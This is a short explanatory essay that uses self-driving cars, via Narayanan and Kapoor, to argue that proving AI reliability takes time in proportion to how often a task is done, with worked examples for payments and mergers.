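Self-driving cars are a clear case of data from the physical world arriving slowly. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but took decades because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on the road.

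American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would take three years, and a major change to the software would weaken the evidence. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, but they still cannot let unsafe software practise freely in traffic.

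Most office work does not have this problem. A model can draft a contract a hundred times without harming anyone, and a lawyer can read the draft before it goes out, whereas a car cannot wait for someone to approve a turn. But the car companies owned the vehicles and could record everything, an advantage most office work lacks. The comparison applies best to actions that affect other people and are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, ordering a drug or negotiating with a supplier.

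How long it takes to show that an AI is reliable depends on how often it does the task. To show that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one payment in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 payments without a serious mistake, and a large business may make that many in a week. A team that completes ten mergers a year would need 30 years to show that an AI adviser spoils fewer than one in a hundred. A copy of the team's software would let the AI practise the paperwork at any speed, but it would not find out any sooner whether the mergers succeeded.
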